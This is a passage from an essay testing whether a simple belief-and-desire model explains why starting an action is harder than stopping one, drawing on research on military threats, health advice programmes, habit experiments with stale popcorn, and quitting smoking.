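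Counting the countries that never started a crisis would not solve the problem, because many of them may never have wanted to attack. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a report from the Dutch research institute HCSS, adds that others may have lacked the means or held back for unrelated reasons. In the two-cause model, a country that stays at peace may have had both the belief and the desire needed to attack until a threat removed one, or it may never have had either.

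Compellent threats leave better records because a country usually has to say what it wants. In Sechser's data, challengers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those that spent less. Sechser argues that giving in to a powerful country damages the target's reputation more, which gives the target a reason to resist. But countries also choose when to make threats, and weaker ones may do so only when they are fairly sure of success.

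Sometimes it isn't clear whether a threat is deterrent or compellent. The United States saw its threats to protect Taiwan in the 1950s as deterrence, but Lebow and Stein argued that from the Chinese point of view they were compellence, because they forced China to accept the division of its country. Sechser classifies threats by whether the demand would change the material situation. This lets researchers count cases consistently, but a target that feels robbed may still resist a threat classified as deterrent as if it were compellent.

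We therefore can't learn from the history of military threats whether preventing an action is easier than producing one. Even if we could, the explanation for any difference might have nothing to do with beliefs and desires.

### Advice to act and advice to refrain

Health programmes allow a closer comparison, because some mainly tell people to start things and others mainly tell them to stop. In *Action and inaction in multi-behaviour recommendations*, Albarracín, Wilson and colleagues (2018) combined 150 reports on programmes that targeted at least two of diet, exercise and smoking. They classed each recommendation as action, such as eating more fruit, or inaction, such as eating less fat or giving up cigarettes. The table shows how much participants improved, in standard deviations, with the number of groups in brackets.

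| Programmes | Mostly inaction | Equal numbers | Mostly action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 (30) | 0.11 (106) | 0.19 (80) |
| Those that included smoking | 0.26 (28) | 0.10 (76) | 0.36 (10) |

Across all programmes, people improved more when most of the advice was to refrain from something. To illustrate the difference, Albarracín and colleagues use men who weigh 172 pounds on average, for whom an effect of 0.35 would mean losing about 16 pounds and an effect of 0.19 about 9. When smoking was one of the targets, programmes that mostly recommended action did better.

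Of the 30 groups that received mostly inaction advice, 28 were in programmes that included smoking. Leaving out the other two lowers the average from 0.35 to 0.26, although the second row also adjusts for the length of the programme and whether participants had volunteered. Those two groups may therefore account for much of the apparent advantage of inaction. The reversal for smoking is also uncertain, because it depends on only ten groups that received mostly action advice.

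Nobody randomly assigned people to action or inaction programmes. Most programmes mixed the two kinds of advice, and the outcomes included measures such as body weight, which can fall because someone eats less or walks more. Albarracín and colleagues think it is too early to recommend one kind of advice over the other. They had predicted only that mixing the two equally would work worst, on the theory that holding back in one area makes it easier to hold back in another.

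Even a clear advantage for inaction would not have confirmed the two-cause model, because advice to refrain may remove neither the belief nor the desire. A smoker told to stop still wants a cigarette and still believes there are some in his pocket.

Newer research doesn't settle the question. In *Healthcare-delivered lifestyle recommendations and their association with health behaviors in Iran* (2026), tobacco users who had received advice to quit had 1.83 times the odds of trying to quit, while people who had received advice to exercise had only 1.21 times the odds of being active enough. But trying to quit is easier than quitting, and health workers may give advice to quit more often to people who say they want to stop. Advice to eat less salt, which also asks people to refrain, had no positive association of this kind.

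*Effectiveness of different intervention designs for improving physical activity in adults* covers trials up to February 2025 in people with conditions that affect the heart or metabolism. Compared with usual care or very little help, education added about 2,050 steps a day, programmes built on motivation and goals added 1,340, and programmes that taught techniques for changing behaviour added 3,290. The estimates are too uncertain to rank the programmes reliably. The true figure for education, for example, could be anywhere from about 370 to 3,740. Still, information alone seems to have got people walking more. Many of these patients probably already had a reason to look after their health, so they may have needed only a change in belief to start.

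### Habits that outlast the desire

The model is worse at explaining actions that people carry out without considering whether they still want to. According to diary studies described in *Habits* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006), much everyday behaviour is habitual repetition. *A New Look at Habits and the Interface Between Habits and Goals* (Wood and Neal, 2007) explains that cues that have accompanied an action in the past come to control it when it is a habit. The cue can be a place, a person who is usually there, or the step that normally precedes the action.

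A habit can continue after a person has lost the relevant belief. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who walks up to the usual entrance of his office building although he knows that it is closed for renovation. He thinks about where he is going only when he reaches the barrier, and then turns towards another door.

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested whether a habit can also survive the loss of the desire. They gave people popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. In the first experiment, 98 people ate it in a cinema while watching film trailers, and 60 ate it in a meeting room while watching music videos. Everyone disliked the stale popcorn, including those who said they often ate popcorn at the cinema.

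In the cinema, people who rarely ate popcorn there ate 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale than when it was fresh. Those with a strong habit ate about 63 per cent of the box either way. In the meeting room, people with the same habit ate 23 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale. Among people with a strong habit, then, disliking the stale popcorn affected how much they ate only when they were away from the usual setting.

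The second experiment took place entirely in a cinema, with 89 people. Some had to eat with their usual hand and others with the opposite hand. Among people with a strong habit, those using their usual hand again ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh. Those using the other hand ate less stale popcorn than fresh, by 13 per cent of the box, though this difference could be due to chance.

The evidence is suggestive, but both experiments were small. Finding no clear difference between stale and fresh popcorn does not show that there was none. In the first experiment, the results are compatible with people with a strong habit eating anything from 23 per cent of the box less to 4 per cent more when the popcorn was stale. Neal and colleagues also recruited the cinema and meeting-room groups separately, so the two may have differed in other ways.

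The experiments also left out anyone who refused the popcorn or didn't eat any, so they measured how much people ate once they had started. Similarly, the drug in the semaglutide trial changed how much people drank but not how often. Someone with a strong habit might still turn down stale popcorn at the counter. The participants may also have had other reasons to eat, such as keeping their hands busy, although that wouldn't easily explain why switching hands made a difference.

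If habits work as Neal and colleagues suggest, they are an exception to both halves of the asymmetry. A familiar cue can start the action without any new belief or desire, and removing the original desire may not stop it. Changing the setting or making the action awkward might. If Anne goes to the post office out of habit, catching her at the door and asking where she is going might work better than reminding her that she has nothing to send, because the question makes her think about what she is doing.

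### Giving up something for good

People smoke out of habit and for several separate reasons. A smoker may want nicotine, a break from work and the company of colleagues outside, so he may still light up when one of these reasons is removed. This might help explain why action advice did better in the programmes that included smoking, if that result is real, since such advice can give people something else to do.

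People also judge success differently when the aim is to give something up. Getting Anne to the post office once counts as producing an action, but keeping a smoker from having one cigarette doesn't count as getting him to quit. Suppose he normally smokes 20 a day and has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each one, independently of the others. His chance of not smoking is about 82 per cent for a day (0.99^20) and only about 24 per cent for a week. Someone who takes up a daily walk, by contrast, can miss one day in the first week and still have taken up walking.

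Diets have a similar problem, and eating, unlike smoking, can't be given up altogether. A person who wants to eat less has to refuse second helpings while still accepting first ones, so the cues for eating remain. She may also have one reason for snacking at her desk and another for having dessert with friends.

### Where the simple model applies

The rule "two changes to start, one to stop" holds only if the person is acting deliberately and for one main reason. We also need to know which of the necessary beliefs and desires they already have. Few of the cases outside the laboratory meet all these conditions.

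| Case | Deliberate? | One main reason? | Starting state known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monkey and the grapes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military threats | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
| Taking up exercise | At first | Varies | Rarely |
| Giving up smoking | Partly | Rarely | Partly |
| Popcorn at the cinema, with a strong habit | Mostly not | Unclear | Partly |

Governments usually deliberate before they go to war, but a government is not a single mind. Schelling noted that changing what individuals think may be neither necessary nor sufficient to change what a government does. Exercise becomes less deliberate as it turns into a habit, which should make it easier to keep up and harder to stop. Researchers who know that a person smokes often don't know why.

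A fairer test would use a single event that people have no habit of attending, such as a film screening in a town hall. Researchers could ask residents whether they knew about the screening and wanted to see the film. Among those who did not know about it and did not want to see the film, they could randomly tell some the time and place, others why the film was worth seeing, and others both. Among those who planned to go, they could move the screening to another town for some and offer others a free copy to watch at home. Attendance would then show how many of these changes it takes to get someone to go or to keep someone from going.
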